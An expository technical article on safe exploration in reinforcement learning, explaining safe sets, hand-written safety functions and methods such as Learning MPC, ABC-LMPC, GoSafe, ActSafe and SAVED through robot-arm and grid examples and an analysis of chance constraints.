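# Confining exploration to known safe behaviour, and the need for a safety function

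## What safe exploration asks for

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without doing serious harm. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. To improve, the program has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A bad choice in a video game loses some points, but on a road or in a hospital it can cause an injury that later learning does not undo.

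Some methods limit harm by keeping the agent close to situations that earlier successful runs passed through. Most of these methods also need a safety function, a rule that separates permitted situations from forbidden ones, and this is often harder to obtain than the runs.

### Why trial and error is dangerous

An ordinary reinforcement learner can find out that a situation is harmful only by getting into it. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) give the example of a program that has to drive a car over a cliff before it can learn to stay away from the edge. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that two common exploration methods, epsilon-greedy and R-max, have no mechanism for avoiding danger. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action some fraction of the time, and R-max treats untried actions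 as if they were good. They thought more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because consistently following a bad plan may do more damage than acting at random.

The obvious way to explore safely is to use a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Thananjeyan (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, a dissertation on robot learning, says that most impressive results in the field exist only in simulation because of the consequences of unsafe actions. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, acknowledge that a faithful simulator more or less removes the problem of safe exploration, but add that robots and cars rarely have one because the physics is complicated and data for any particular task are scarce. A policy trained in an imperfect simulator still encounters unfamiliar situations when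 it continues learning in the real world.

Engineers had worked on safe learning for decades (Thananjeyan traces the methods back to the 1970s), but Amodei and colleagues gave the problem its usual name within AI safety. They listed safe exploration as one of five research problems, alongside side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and robustness to changed conditions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the list as commonly cited. Their example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

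Amodei and colleagues also saw that programming a response to each danger would not always be enough. A designer can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, and this works well as long as only a few things can go wrong and the designer knows all of them. But a machine that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways for anybody to list. Later work has combined two of the alternatives they sketched. One uses demonstrations to set a baseline and limits how far the learner strays from it, and the other lets the learner explore freely inside a region that people already know to be safe.

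### A robot arm and a post

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a single example, in which a robot arm on a bench has to move its gripper to a target with a post in the way.

The *state*, written $x$, is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next: here the angle and speed of each joint, and the position of the post. An *action*, $u$, is the command that the motors receive for the next fraction of a second. A *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule that picks an action in each state, and it is the thing that learning changes. The *reward*, $r(x,u)$, is the score for each step. A learner ordinarily looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

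$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(x_t,u_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the arm the reward can be very plain. Thananjeyan's version is a cost of 1 for every step spent away from the target and 0 once the gripper is there, so that the best policy is simply the quickest.

A *constraint* is a condition that the machine must respect however much reward it could gain by breaking it. It usually takes the form $g(x)\le 0$. If people want every part of the arm to stay at least five centimetres from the post, $g(x)$ can be five centimetres minus the smallest distance between the arm and the post. States that satisfy the constraint are *allowed*, and the rest are *forbidden*. If people instead subtracted points for each collision, an ordinary learner would have to collide to discover the penalty, which is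 the same problem as in the cliff example.

A *demonstration* is a recorded run of the task by a person or a hand-built controller. For example, a person might steer the arm by remote control in a wide arc around the post. The run is slow, but the arm reaches the target without hitting anything.

A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the present state and action, $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$. Engineers can derive it from physics or fit it to recorded runs. With this model, the arm can use *model predictive control*, or MPC. At each step, the controller considers many possible sequences of, say, ten actions and uses the model to predict where each would lead. It discards the sequences that break a constraint, picks the best of the rest, and sends only the first action of that sequence to the motors. Then it measures the new state and plans again. The number of steps in each plan is the *planning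 horizon*. A short horizon keeps the computation manageable but makes the controller shortsighted. Thananjeyan gives the example of a race car whose planner does not look far enough ahead to account for the next curve.

In these terms safe exploration asks for a policy that earns a high reward, and it puts a condition on the way there as well as on the result. Yang and colleagues state the condition strictly. Every state that the machine visits must satisfy the constraint, under every intermediate policy it uses while learning, and the machine may not escape by breaking off a run just before the crash. Much other work settles for less. A common formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, attaches a cost $c$ to violations and asks only that the expected total stay within a budget,

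$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} c(x_t,u_t)\right]\le d.$$

Thananjeyan's informal goal, to learn the task well "without encountering too many unsafe states", lies near this end. The looser version is easier to compute with, but *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) points out that an expected total does not directly show whether the present state is leading towards a violation, and that the learner has less to learn from as violations become rare. The word "safe" in this literature can therefore mean either no collisions or fewer collisions.

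Yang and colleagues argue that a learner with no prior knowledge of how its surroundings behave can hardly meet the strict version, because it could only discover dangerous transitions by making them. Someone therefore has to give the learner some knowledge in advance, and methods differ mainly in what knowledge they require.

### Two sets under one name

Researchers use the phrase "safe set" for at least two collections of states that need separate names. One is the set of allowed states, those that satisfy the constraints people care about. Hao and colleagues use the phrase in this way, and so does *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026). The other is a set with a history. In the part of the dissertation that deals with learning from past successes, Thananjeyan takes the runs before run $j$ that ended at the target without a violation, calls the set of their numbers $M_j$, and defines

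$$SS^{j}=\bigcup_{k\in M_j}\{x^{k}_{0},x^{k}_{1},x^{k}_{2},\ldots\}.$$

For methods built on past successes, the relevant "safe set" contains every state from every successful run so far, including demonstrations. The other collection known by that name is better called the allowed states.

A program can record the safe set by keeping a log, which only needs to include whether each run ended well. This is easy to determine for the arm. A person steered the demonstrations and would have noticed a collision, and during learning Thananjeyan generally treats a violation as serious enough to stop the run and have someone reset the machine.

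A log of successful demonstrations is not enough to determine which states are allowed. Suppose that every demonstration keeps the arm half a metre from the post. A quicker path would pass ten centimetres from it, which the constraint permits, and a still quicker path would go straight through it. The log contains neither path, so the information about which of them is forbidden has to come from another source.

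If the arm never left its safe set, this gap would not matter, but then it could at best splice together pieces of runs that it had already made. To find a better route it has to go through new states. The methods in this family let it do so on condition that each plan finishes back in the safe set. For a plan of $H$ steps starting at time $t$, with $\mathcal{X}$ for the allowed states, the requirement is roughly

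$$x_{t+H}\in SS^{j}\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{t+i}\in\mathcal{X}\ \text{ for } i=0,1,\ldots,H.$$

The controller can check the plan's final state against the log or an approximation of it. To check the states in between, it needs a *safety function*, a rule that classifies any state as allowed or forbidden.

The plan must end in the safe set, even though every state along it is already allowed, because a violation can be unavoidable from an allowed state. Suppose the gripper is moving straight at the post at one metre per second, and its motors can slow it by at most two metres per second in each second. It needs 25 centimetres to stop. At 20 centimetres from the post, its state is still allowed, but if it has no room to swerve, it will hit the post whatever the controller does. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also uses a braking example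 to distinguish the states that satisfy the constraints from the smaller set in which a robot can keep satisfying them.

Control engineers often reserve "safe set" for sets of this last kind, which adds a third meaning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls the allowed states the "constraint set" or "allowable set", and calls a subset of them safe only if a system that starts in the subset stays in it. Finding the largest such set takes a lot of computation. One standard approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the forbidden states over a grid. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) notes that the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so ten grid points for each make $10^{14}$ states.

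A log of successes avoids much of the work of computing a safe set exactly. If the arm has once gone from a given state to the target without a collision, the log contains a way to avoid collisions from that state. This is certain to work again only if the arm would respond the same way a second time. The safe set built from these states will also be much smaller than the largest set an exact computation could find, but for a machine with many joints it may be the only one of the two that anyone can obtain.

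### Where a safety function can come from

The safety function for the arm and the post takes one line of code, provided that the program has the post's position. Many methods assume a situation like this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) builds its constraints from limits on each quantity in the state, boundaries to stay within and obstacles to avoid. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires formulas both for the constraints and for how they change with the state. Even when people can write such constraints, the constraints are usually too restrictive, according to Yang and colleagues, and leave the machine a region so small that its policy becomes overly conservative.

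The constraint is harder to write down if the program has a camera image instead of the post's known position. A colour image of 96 by 72 pixels, the size that Rahtz and colleagues use, is a list of 20,736 numbers. "Five centimetres from the post" is still clear to a person looking at the picture, but no obvious inequality on those numbers expresses it. The constraint may also concern something that nobody would measure in centimetres, such as broken objects or damage to the surroundings, which are among Thananjeyan's examples of unsafe states.

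The camera may also fail to show the danger, because the post is behind a box or because the danger comes from the weight of what the gripper is holding. Control theory therefore distinguishes the state from the measurement. Schoellig and colleagues write the measurement as $y=h(x,v)$, a function of the true state $x$ and sensor noise $v$, and two different states can produce the same $y$. If one of them is allowed and the other forbidden, no rule based only on the current measurement can classify both correctly.

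Rahtz and colleagues list several other assumptions that researchers have relied on for safe exploration: the designer knows all the unsafe states beforehand, the state space is reasonably smooth, a safe policy already exists to start from, or a separate system can judge each action. Each is reasonable for some machines, but none is much help for a robot arm that detects the post only through a camera and has only a few cautious demonstrations to learn from.

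When a learner starts from recorded safe behaviour, people can define what counts as safe in four main ways. They can write the safety function by hand and let demonstrations supply the rest, as in SAVED, a method that Thananjeyan describes for robots whose state is a short list of measured quantities. They can label examples as safe or unsafe and train a neural network, called a *safety classifier*, to label new images. They can drop the separate function and treat anything too unlike the demonstrations as forbidden. Or they can judge behaviour simulated by a learned model before the machine tries anything similar in the real world, as in ReQueST, the method that Rahtz and colleagues use.

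## What past successes can guarantee when the dynamics are known

SAVED builds on an older method, Learning Model Predictive Control (LMPC), which assumes much more favourable conditions. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, designed it for machines that repeat one task from the same starting state, such as a race car driving laps of the same track. The designer has an exact dynamics model and a formula for the constraints, but does not know the best route. They proved that under these conditions the controller never breaks a constraint and each run performs at least as well as the one before. The proof is short and shows how much of the guarantee comes from the log of past runs and how much people must supply separately.

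### The planning problem

The controller uses the log in two ways. Each plan must end in $SS^j$, the safe set defined above. The log also puts a price on ending in each of those states. Let $h(x,u)$ be the cost of one step, which is zero when the machine rests at the goal and positive everywhere else. If run $i$ passed through state $x$ at time $t$, then getting from $x$ to the goal cost

$$\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}h(x^i_k,u^i_k),$$

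and the controller can read this number off the record. $Q^j(x)$ is the smallest such number among the earlier successful runs that passed through $x$. For states outside the log it is infinite.

At time $t$ of run $j$ the controller solves

$$V^j(x_t)=\min_{u_t,\ldots,u_{t+H-1}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1}h(x_k,u_k)+Q^j(x_{t+H})\right]$$

subject to

$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\qquad x_k\in\mathcal{X},\qquad u_k\in\mathcal{U},\qquad x_{t+H}\in SS^j,$$

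where $\mathcal{X}$ is again the set of allowed states and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of commands that the motors can carry out. Because of the term $Q^j$, the controller compares whole routes to the goal even though it plans only $H$ steps: it counts the cost of following an old run for the rest of the way.

### Why a valid plan always exists

The argument starts from the assumption that run 0 reached the goal without breaking a constraint. Rosolia and Borrelli think this is easy to satisfy in many applications, since one can usually get a race car round a track by driving it very slowly.

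Every run begins in the same state, so at the start of run $j$ the controller can copy the first $H$ actions of run 0. These actions take the system only through allowed states and end in a state in the log. So there is at least one valid plan at time 0.

Now suppose that the controller has a valid plan at some time $t$, leading through $x_{t+1}$ and so on to $x_{t+H}$. It carries out the first action. The model is exact and nothing disturbs the machine, so the machine arrives at precisely the predicted $x_{t+1}$, and the remaining $H-1$ actions would still take it to $x_{t+H}$. That last state is in the log, which means that some earlier run was there, took an action $u'$ and moved on to a state $x'$ that is in the log too. The controller can drop the action that it has just used and put $u'$ at the end:

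$$(u_{t+1},\;u_{t+2},\;\ldots,\;u_{t+H-1},\;u').$$

This plan has $H$ steps, keeps to allowed states and ends in the safe set. So if a valid plan exists at one time step, one also exists at the next, and so on for the whole run. If the old plan ended at the goal, $u'$ is the action of staying there, which is why Rosolia and Borrelli require the goal to be a state in which the machine can rest.

The controller does not have to follow this plan. It is a fallback, and the optimisation may find something cheaper.

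### Why no run costs more than the last

The fallback also limits the cost. Take $u'$ from the cheapest recorded run through $x_{t+H}$. Compared with the plan at time $t$, the fallback leaves out the step that the machine has already paid for, and the cost of $u'$ plus the best recorded cost from $x'$ is at most $Q^j(x_{t+H})$. Hence

$$V^j(x_{t+1})\le V^j(x_t)-h(x_t,u_t).$$

Adding up these inequalities over the whole run shows that the total actually paid, $J^j$, is at most $V^j(x_0)$, because $V^j$ can never fall below zero. At the start of run $j$ the controller could also have copied run $j-1$, so $V^j(x_0)$ is at most what that run cost. Together,

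$$J^j\le V^j(x_0)\le J^{j-1}.$$

If every step taken before reaching the goal has a cost of at least some fixed positive amount, the same inequality implies that the machine reaches the goal. $V^j$ starts at a finite value and falls by at least that amount on each such step, so there can be only finitely many of them. Run $j$ is then added to the log, and the next run has at least as many states to plan back to.

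Each assumption supports a different part of this proof. The fallback starts from the right place only if the dynamics model is exact and the controller can measure the full state. Its first $H-1$ steps satisfy the given constraints because the controller checked them when it made the plan, and only the last step comes from the log. The cost result also requires an optimiser that never returns a plan worse than the fallback.

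The result guarantees that runs do not get worse, but not that they improve. Rosolia and Borrelli show that if the runs settle on one route, the problem is strictly convex and some technical conditions hold, then that route is optimal between any two points along it. Obstacles make the problem non-convex, and then the route may only be the best among similar routes. In their test with a simplified car and an elliptical obstacle, the first run took 39 steps and the following runs took 21, 18, 17 and 16. A separate solver, started from the 16-step route, found nothing better nearby. In another version, they did not give the controller the car's acceleration limit, so it had to estimate the limit while driving. After seven runs it had the right value and again needed 16 steps, though the rest of its model was exact from the start.

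### A grid with one forbidden cell

For example, suppose a machine moves on a grid, one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. It starts at $(0,0)$, its goal is $(4,0)$, and the cell $(2,0)$ between them is forbidden. Each step costs 1 until the machine reaches the goal, where staying costs nothing. The demonstration goes up column 0 to $(0,2)$, along row 2 to $(4,2)$ and down column 4 to the goal, which takes 8 steps. The log holds the nine cells visited, with recorded costs from 8 at the start down to 0 at the goal.

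Let the horizon be 4. In the first run after the demonstration, the controller does the following:

| Moves made | Position | Best valid plan ends at | Cost of plan plus recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | (2,2) | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 1 | (0,1) | (4,1) | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 2 | (1,1) | (4,0) | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| 3 | (2,1) | (4,0) | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| 4 | (3,1) | (4,0) | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| 5 | (4,1) | (4,0) | 1 + 0 = 1 |
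| 6 | (4,0) | at the goal | 0 |

The first plan is no better than the demonstration. Several plans tie at 8, and going right first instead of up leads to a run of the same length. After one move, $(4,1)$ is within four steps by a route along row 1 that the demonstration never took. Its recorded cost is 1, so the whole run takes 6 steps. The straight line of 4 steps is not allowed, and any detour adds at least 2, so 6 is the minimum.

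If the controller no longer tests the intermediate cells but still requires the plan to end in the safe set, it can plan four moves to the right from $(0,0)$. This plan is allowed because it ends at the goal, which is in the safe set, and its cost of 4 is lower than that of any other plan. The machine therefore drives through the forbidden cell $(2,0)$. Planning again after each move does not help, since the lowest-cost plan from $(1,0)$ still goes through that cell.

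So the safe set does not replace the safety function, because the rule about the end of the plan does not restrict what the machine does on the way there.

Rosolia and Borrelli count a run as successful if it ends at the goal, which is harmless in their method because the planner has already kept every run within the constraints. But if the 4-step run entered the log, $(2,0)$ would join the safe set with a recorded cost of 2, and later plans could end there. Thananjeyan's definition avoids this by excluding runs with violations. A person can spot violations in real runs, but cannot check the tens of thousands of states that a planner may predict before each action.

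Two alternatives to the test fail on the grid. If every cell of a plan had to be in the log, the machine would be safe, but it could never cross row 1 and would always take 8 steps. If the controller treated everything between logged cells as safe, it would wrongly accept $(2,0)$, which lies halfway between the start and the goal.

Rosolia and Borrelli suggest filling in the space between logged states in this way because planning over a list of separate points is slow. They replace the list with its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the points. This keeps the guarantees when the dynamics are linear and the costs and constraints are convex. The guarantees are generally lost for nonlinear dynamics, although Rosolia and Borrelli report using the shortcut successfully for autonomous racing. They also describe a slower method that keeps the proof valid. It solves a separate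 problem for each logged end state, skipping any state whose recorded cost is already higher than the total cost of the previous plan.

### What changes when the machine is noisy

Rosolia and Borrelli state that disturbances remove all of these guarantees. If something pushes the machine off course, it is no longer at the predicted $x_{t+1}$, and the remaining actions in the fallback plan may lead to an obstacle instead of the safe set.

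They dealt with the linear case in *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019). Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *ABC-LMPC*, extended the approach to nonlinear machines, with dynamics

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is a random disturbance from a known distribution that never leaves a bounded set $\mathcal{W}$. One successful run is now weaker evidence, because the same actions could turn out differently next time. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore put into the safe set every state that the controller could have reached under any possible disturbances. If the controller uses policy $\pi$ from the start $x_0$, then

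$$R_0=\{x_0\},\qquad R_{t+1}=\{f(x,\pi(x),w):x\in R_t,\;w\in\mathcal{W}\},$$

and the run contributes all the sets $R_0,R_1,R_2,\ldots$ to the safe set, which also includes the goal. From any state in this collection, the old policy leads to another state in the collection whatever the disturbance does. Control engineers call such a set *robust control invariant*. It supplies the last step of the fallback plan, as the single recorded action $u'$ did before.

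ABC-LMPC also plans over sequences of policies, so later moves can respond to earlier disturbances. A plan must keep the system within the allowed states and end in the safe set for every disturbance in $\mathcal{W}$. Among the plans that meet these conditions, the controller picks the one with the lowest expected cost. Constraints are therefore guaranteed to hold even in the worst case, but the cost from a given start is non-increasing only on average, so an unlucky run may cost more than the one before it.

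Thananjeyan and colleagues also relax the requirement of a fixed starting state. From a state in the safe set, the controller searches for a short excursion that leaves the set and returns under every disturbance. States near the end of the excursion can then serve as new starting points. In one simulation, this let them do without demonstrations. They began with a pendulum hanging down, where it can rest, and let the controller move its starting points higher. Once these were close enough to upright, they switched the goal to the upright position. A goal at which the machine can already stay can therefore replace the first successful run in the original proof, as long as the dynamics and constraints are known.

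The algorithm they ran is looser than the one in the proof, because nobody can compute the exact sets for most nonlinear machines. They instead recorded five runs per round, which captured only some of the reachable states, so the resulting set is not invariant. Before every move, the optimiser tried 400 action sequences of 15 steps in each of five search rounds, or 30,000 imagined states, and added a very large penalty to sequences that broke a constraint. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019) had already gone further from the proof in *Extending Deep Model Predictive Control with Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations*. Their algorithm, SAVED, learns its dynamics and approximates the safe set with a density model.

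Even so, the ABC-LMPC controller violated no constraints in the tests with obstacles. For a simulated point mass that had to go round an obstacle, the demonstrations had an average cost of 42.58, which the controller reduced to about 20. For a seven-jointed arm, the cost fell from 37.77 to about 18. The arm test resembles the example of the robot arm and the post, since the program was given the position of a circular obstacle and could compute its distance from every link. The program did not model collisions between parts of the arm, so an arm that passed through itself would have counted as safe.

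### Enlarging a safe set from measurements

LMPC needs a rule for states the machine has never visited. Some other methods start from a few policies known to be safe, measure what happens, and work out how far they can depart from those policies. These methods replace part of the missing knowledge with assumptions about how quickly things can change.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, build on an earlier algorithm called SafeOpt, which tunes the settings of a controller by experiment and needs no dynamics model. For each run the experimenter measures a safety margin, the smallest distance from a violation at any moment of the run. The algorithm fits these measurements with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and an error range for settings that nobody has tried. Let $l(a)$ be the cautious end of that range for settings $a$, and suppose the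 margin can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the settings. New settings $a'$ then count as safe if

$$l(a)-L\lVert a-a'\rVert\ge 0$$

for some $a$ already in the safe set. If the margin at $a$ is at least 20 centimetres and can shrink by at most 5 centimetres per unit, everything within 4 units is safe.

The "safe set" here is a set of policies. It can have gaps that SafeOpt cannot cross, because all the policies between two safe regions may be dangerous. GoSafe gets past these gaps by also learning the starting states from which each policy is safe. It can then try unknown policies while monitoring the machine's state, and switch to a policy known to be safe if the state reaches the edge of the region from which the machine can recover. Baumann and colleagues prove that all constraints hold throughout learning with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a $\delta$ chosen by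 the user. The proof assumes safe policies to begin with, a valid bound on how fast the margin changes, and continuous monitoring of the state.

In a test on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep balanced, GoSafe tuned two numbers in the controller. It found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than SafeOpt could reach, and the pole never fell. A method that only discourages violations found a similar controller much faster, in 28 and 18 trials, but had 10 and 7 failures along the way. The constraints required two angles to stay below 90 degrees, and those angles are easy to measure. In the example of the arm and the post, GoSafe would not need the post's position in advance, but it would need a reading of the arm's distance from the post during every run, which a camera image does not supply by itself.

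As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, wanted a method for policies with many more settings, because algorithms that keep an explicit set of safe policies work only for simple controllers. ActSafe learns a dynamics model and an estimate of the model's error. With high probability the true dynamics lie within a set $\mathcal{Q}_n$ of plausible models after $n$ episodes. In the practical version a policy counts as safe if

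$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{Q}_n}J_c(\pi,f)\le d,$$

where $J_c$ is the expected total cost of violations and $d$ is the budget. The learner picks safe policies that lead to places where its model is least certain. As it collects data there, the set of plausible models shrinks and more policies pass the test.

This removes the need for exact dynamics but not for a safety function. As and colleagues assume that the cost of every state and action is known, that it changes smoothly, and that some safe policies are available at the start. The guarantee is weaker than LMPC's because it limits only the expected total cost, so a particular run can still include a violation.

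On two simulated balancing tasks with Gaussian process models, ActSafe committed no safety violations while learning. A version that used only the model's average prediction and ignored the error range did commit violations, though it ended with a higher reward. For camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Because networks with random initial weights contain no information about the task, the learner first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for violations. After that, it had far fewer violations than the methods they compared it with. The warm-up was less than 5 per cent of all the data, but it covers the period when the learner has the least information about the task. As and colleagues suggest that in reality it would take place under controlled or supervised conditions.

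## Demonstrations with a hand-written safety function: SAVED

*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2019, revised May 2020) is about robots that repeat a task after someone has demonstrated it slowly. Unlike LMPC, SAVED does not need an exact dynamics model. The robot learns from recorded runs how its motors respond and how far each state is from the goal, but a person still writes the safety function, as in LMPC.

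### The case for writing the constraint by hand

When a few measured quantities describe the state, the safety function can be as short as the one for the robot arm and the post. An engineer can read it, test it on example states, and increase the margin if it is too small. The function also covers states that no run has visited. Writing it requires no collisions, whereas a neural network that learns to distinguish safe from unsafe states usually needs some examples of them.

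Other parts of the problem are much harder to write down. The surgical robot on which Thananjeyan tested SAVED moves its arms with cables and follows commands imprecisely, so its dynamics are difficult to derive from physics. A *dense* cost, which measures the robot's progress at every step, is also hard to get right. If the cost is the straight-line distance to the goal, the robot can get stuck in front of an obstacle because every way round first takes it further from the goal. With demonstrations, people can assign a cost of 1 to every step spent away from the goal and let the robot learn the rest from the data.

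This division of labour requires the robot to start from nearly the same state each time and have a fixed, known goal. Someone must also be able to write the safety function, and there must be a modest number of demonstrations that reach the goal without a violation, though they can be slow and clumsy.

### What SAVED learns from the runs

SAVED models the dynamics with PETS, a method designed to learn from little data (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*). On a simulated running task, PETS needed about an eighth as many samples as soft actor-critic, a widely used method that learns without a dynamics model. Needing fewer samples matters on a real robot, where every run takes time.

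PETS trains five neural networks on the recorded steps. Each takes a state $x$ and an action $u$ and returns a normal distribution over the next state $x'$, with a mean and a variance for each quantity. Training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible, by minimising

$$-\sum_{n}\log f_{\theta}(x'_n\mid x_n,u_n).$$

The variance represents noise in the machine, which remains however much data the robot collects. To represent what the robot has yet to learn, SAVED trains each network on its own random resample of the data. The networks' predictions should then be similar where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce.

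The program predicts the effect of a sequence of actions by simulating it several times from the current state. In SAVED's variant, each simulation, or *rollout*, uses one network throughout and samples each next state from that network's distribution. The rollouts therefore vary both because the machine is noisy and because the networks make different predictions.

A second group of five networks learns a *value function*, $V(x)$, which estimates the remaining cost from a state to the goal. It serves the same purpose as the recorded costs in LMPC. The program first trains it on the demonstrations, where a state 12 steps before the goal has the value 12. During later runs, the program moves $V(x_t)$ towards the cost of the next step plus $V(x_{t+1})$, so the estimates come to reflect the controller's current, faster behaviour. Without a value function, a planner that looks ten steps ahead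 could not rank its plans when the goal is thirty steps away, because every plan would cost 10.

The safe set needs an approximation too. LMPC requires each plan to end exactly on a logged state, but noisy predictions in continuous space will practically never do that. SAVED accepts any state within a distance $\alpha$ of one:

$$\min_{s\in SS^{j}}\lVert x-s\rVert\le\alpha.$$

This is a simple *density model*, a function that gives high values where examples are common. SAVED puts a ball of radius $\alpha$ with constant density around every logged state and accepts any point where the total density, $\rho_\alpha(x)$, is above zero. After each successful run, the program adds the new states. It may also drop very old ones, since the controller can lose the ability to finish from them.

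If $\alpha$ is too large, the approximate safe set can include forbidden states, as the grid from the previous section shows. There the demonstration visited nine cells on a detour round the forbidden cell $(2,0)$. With $\alpha=1$, the approximate safe set also includes the rest of row 1 and the cells $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$, all of which are allowed. With $\alpha=2$, it includes $(2,0)$ as well, because the visited cells $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(2,2)$ are each two units from it.

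Distance between states can also be a poor guide to safety when the state includes speed. Suppose that in a demonstration the gripper was 20 centimetres from the post and moving towards it at 0.3 metres per second. With the brakes from the earlier example, it could have stopped in just over 2 centimetres. At 1 metre per second from the same point, it would need 25 centimetres and would hit the post. These two states are only 0.7 apart in metres and metres per second, so an $\alpha$ of 0.7 would count both as safe. Thananjeyan acknowledges that SAVED assumes a natural measure of distance between states, and that the theoretical guarantees are lost with continuous approximations like this one.

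### The two constraints on a plan

At each step SAVED looks for the sequence of $H$ actions that solves

$$\min_{u_t,\ldots,u_{t+H-1}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}C(x_{t+i},u_{t+i})+V(x_{t+H})\right]$$

subject to

$$\rho_\alpha(x_{t+H})>0,\qquad P\left(x_t,x_{t+1},\ldots,x_{t+H}\in\mathcal{X}\right)\ge\beta.$$

$C$ is the cost of one step, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of allowed states, and the predictions come from the learned dynamics. The density constraint applies only to $x_{t+H}$, the state at the end of the plan. The other constraint applies to every state from the present one on, and the program checks it by calling the person's safety function on each predicted state.

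With the wider $\alpha$ on the grid, the density model would let a plan end at $(2,0)$, but the safety function would still reject it. Conversely, the density model can reject a plan that stays in allowed states but ends far from any past success, for example in a dead end or at a speed no successful run has come near.

The program searches for a good action sequence with the *cross-entropy method*. It draws many sequences at random, scores each by its average cost over the rollouts, shifts the random distribution towards the best ones, and draws again. It discards a sequence if even one rollout ends outside the approximate safe set, but it can keep a sequence with violations in some rollouts, depending on $\beta$.

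### What a tolerance of 20 per cent allows

A condition that has to hold only with a certain probability is a *chance constraint*. SAVED estimates the probability by counting, and discards a sequence if more than a fraction $1-\beta$ of its rollouts contain a forbidden state. Thananjeyan says only that the program simulates each sequence "multiple times", so take 20 rollouts as an example. With $\beta=0.8$, the value for the surgical robot, the limit is

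$$(1-0.8)\times 20=4.$$

The program keeps a sequence with four violating rollouts and discards one with five. A rollout that enters the forbidden region once counts the same as one that stays there for several steps.

If the program divides the 20 rollouts evenly among the five networks, each network gets four. One network could then predict a violation every time, and the plan would still pass as long as the others predicted none. Accepting the plan is reasonable if that network is wrong, but it may be the only one whose share of the data included the relevant accident or near miss.

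Twenty rollouts also give only a rough estimate of the chance of a violation. If the rollouts are independent, a plan with a 30 per cent chance of a violation according to the model will still pass the test about 24 per cent of the time. The search makes this worse because it compares many sequences and selects those that score best on the task objective, which often pass close to obstacles. Setting $\beta=1$ is stricter, since a single violating rollout then rules out the plan, but a plan with a 5 per cent chance of a violation would still pass about 36 per cent of the time.

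These percentages also depend on the learned model. The first demonstrations are slow and the robot is trying to move faster, so it soon plans motions at speeds for which it has little data. Chua and colleagues warn that the variance a network predicts is arbitrary for inputs unlike its training data. If all five networks underestimate how far the arm will overshoot, every rollout can look safe even though the real arm would leave the allowed region.

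### Why this does not limit the risk of a whole run

Even with a perfect model, $\beta$ limits the risk of one plan, and a run is usually longer than a plan. Suppose every step carries an independent 2 per cent risk of a violation that no choice of action can reduce. For a plan of 10 steps the risk is

$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 18\%,$$

which is within the 20 per cent tolerance. Over 30 steps, about the length of a knot-tying run, it is 45 per cent, and over 100 steps it is 87 per cent. Every plan can meet the constraint on a run that will probably violate it.

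The real risk may also be far lower than the tolerance, because the controller plans again after every step and may find a safer plan before it reaches a danger several steps ahead. Setting $\beta=0.8$ therefore does not fix the chance of a violation per run at 20 per cent, or at any other value.

Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, distinguish the kinds of limit that engineers use. For a vehicle with $m$ constraints and a journey of $N$ steps, an *individual* chance constraint limits the risk of breaking one constraint at one step. A *stage-wise* constraint covers all $m$ of them at one step. A *mission-wide* constraint covers all $mN$ together:

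$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_N\in\mathcal{X})\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

They prefer the mission-wide version for tasks such as avoiding collisions, because it limits the chance of a collision over the whole journey, which is usually what people want to know. They also warn that the common term "joint chance constraint" can mean a limit on one step, on the whole mission, or on the states within one planning horizon. SAVED's constraint is the last kind.

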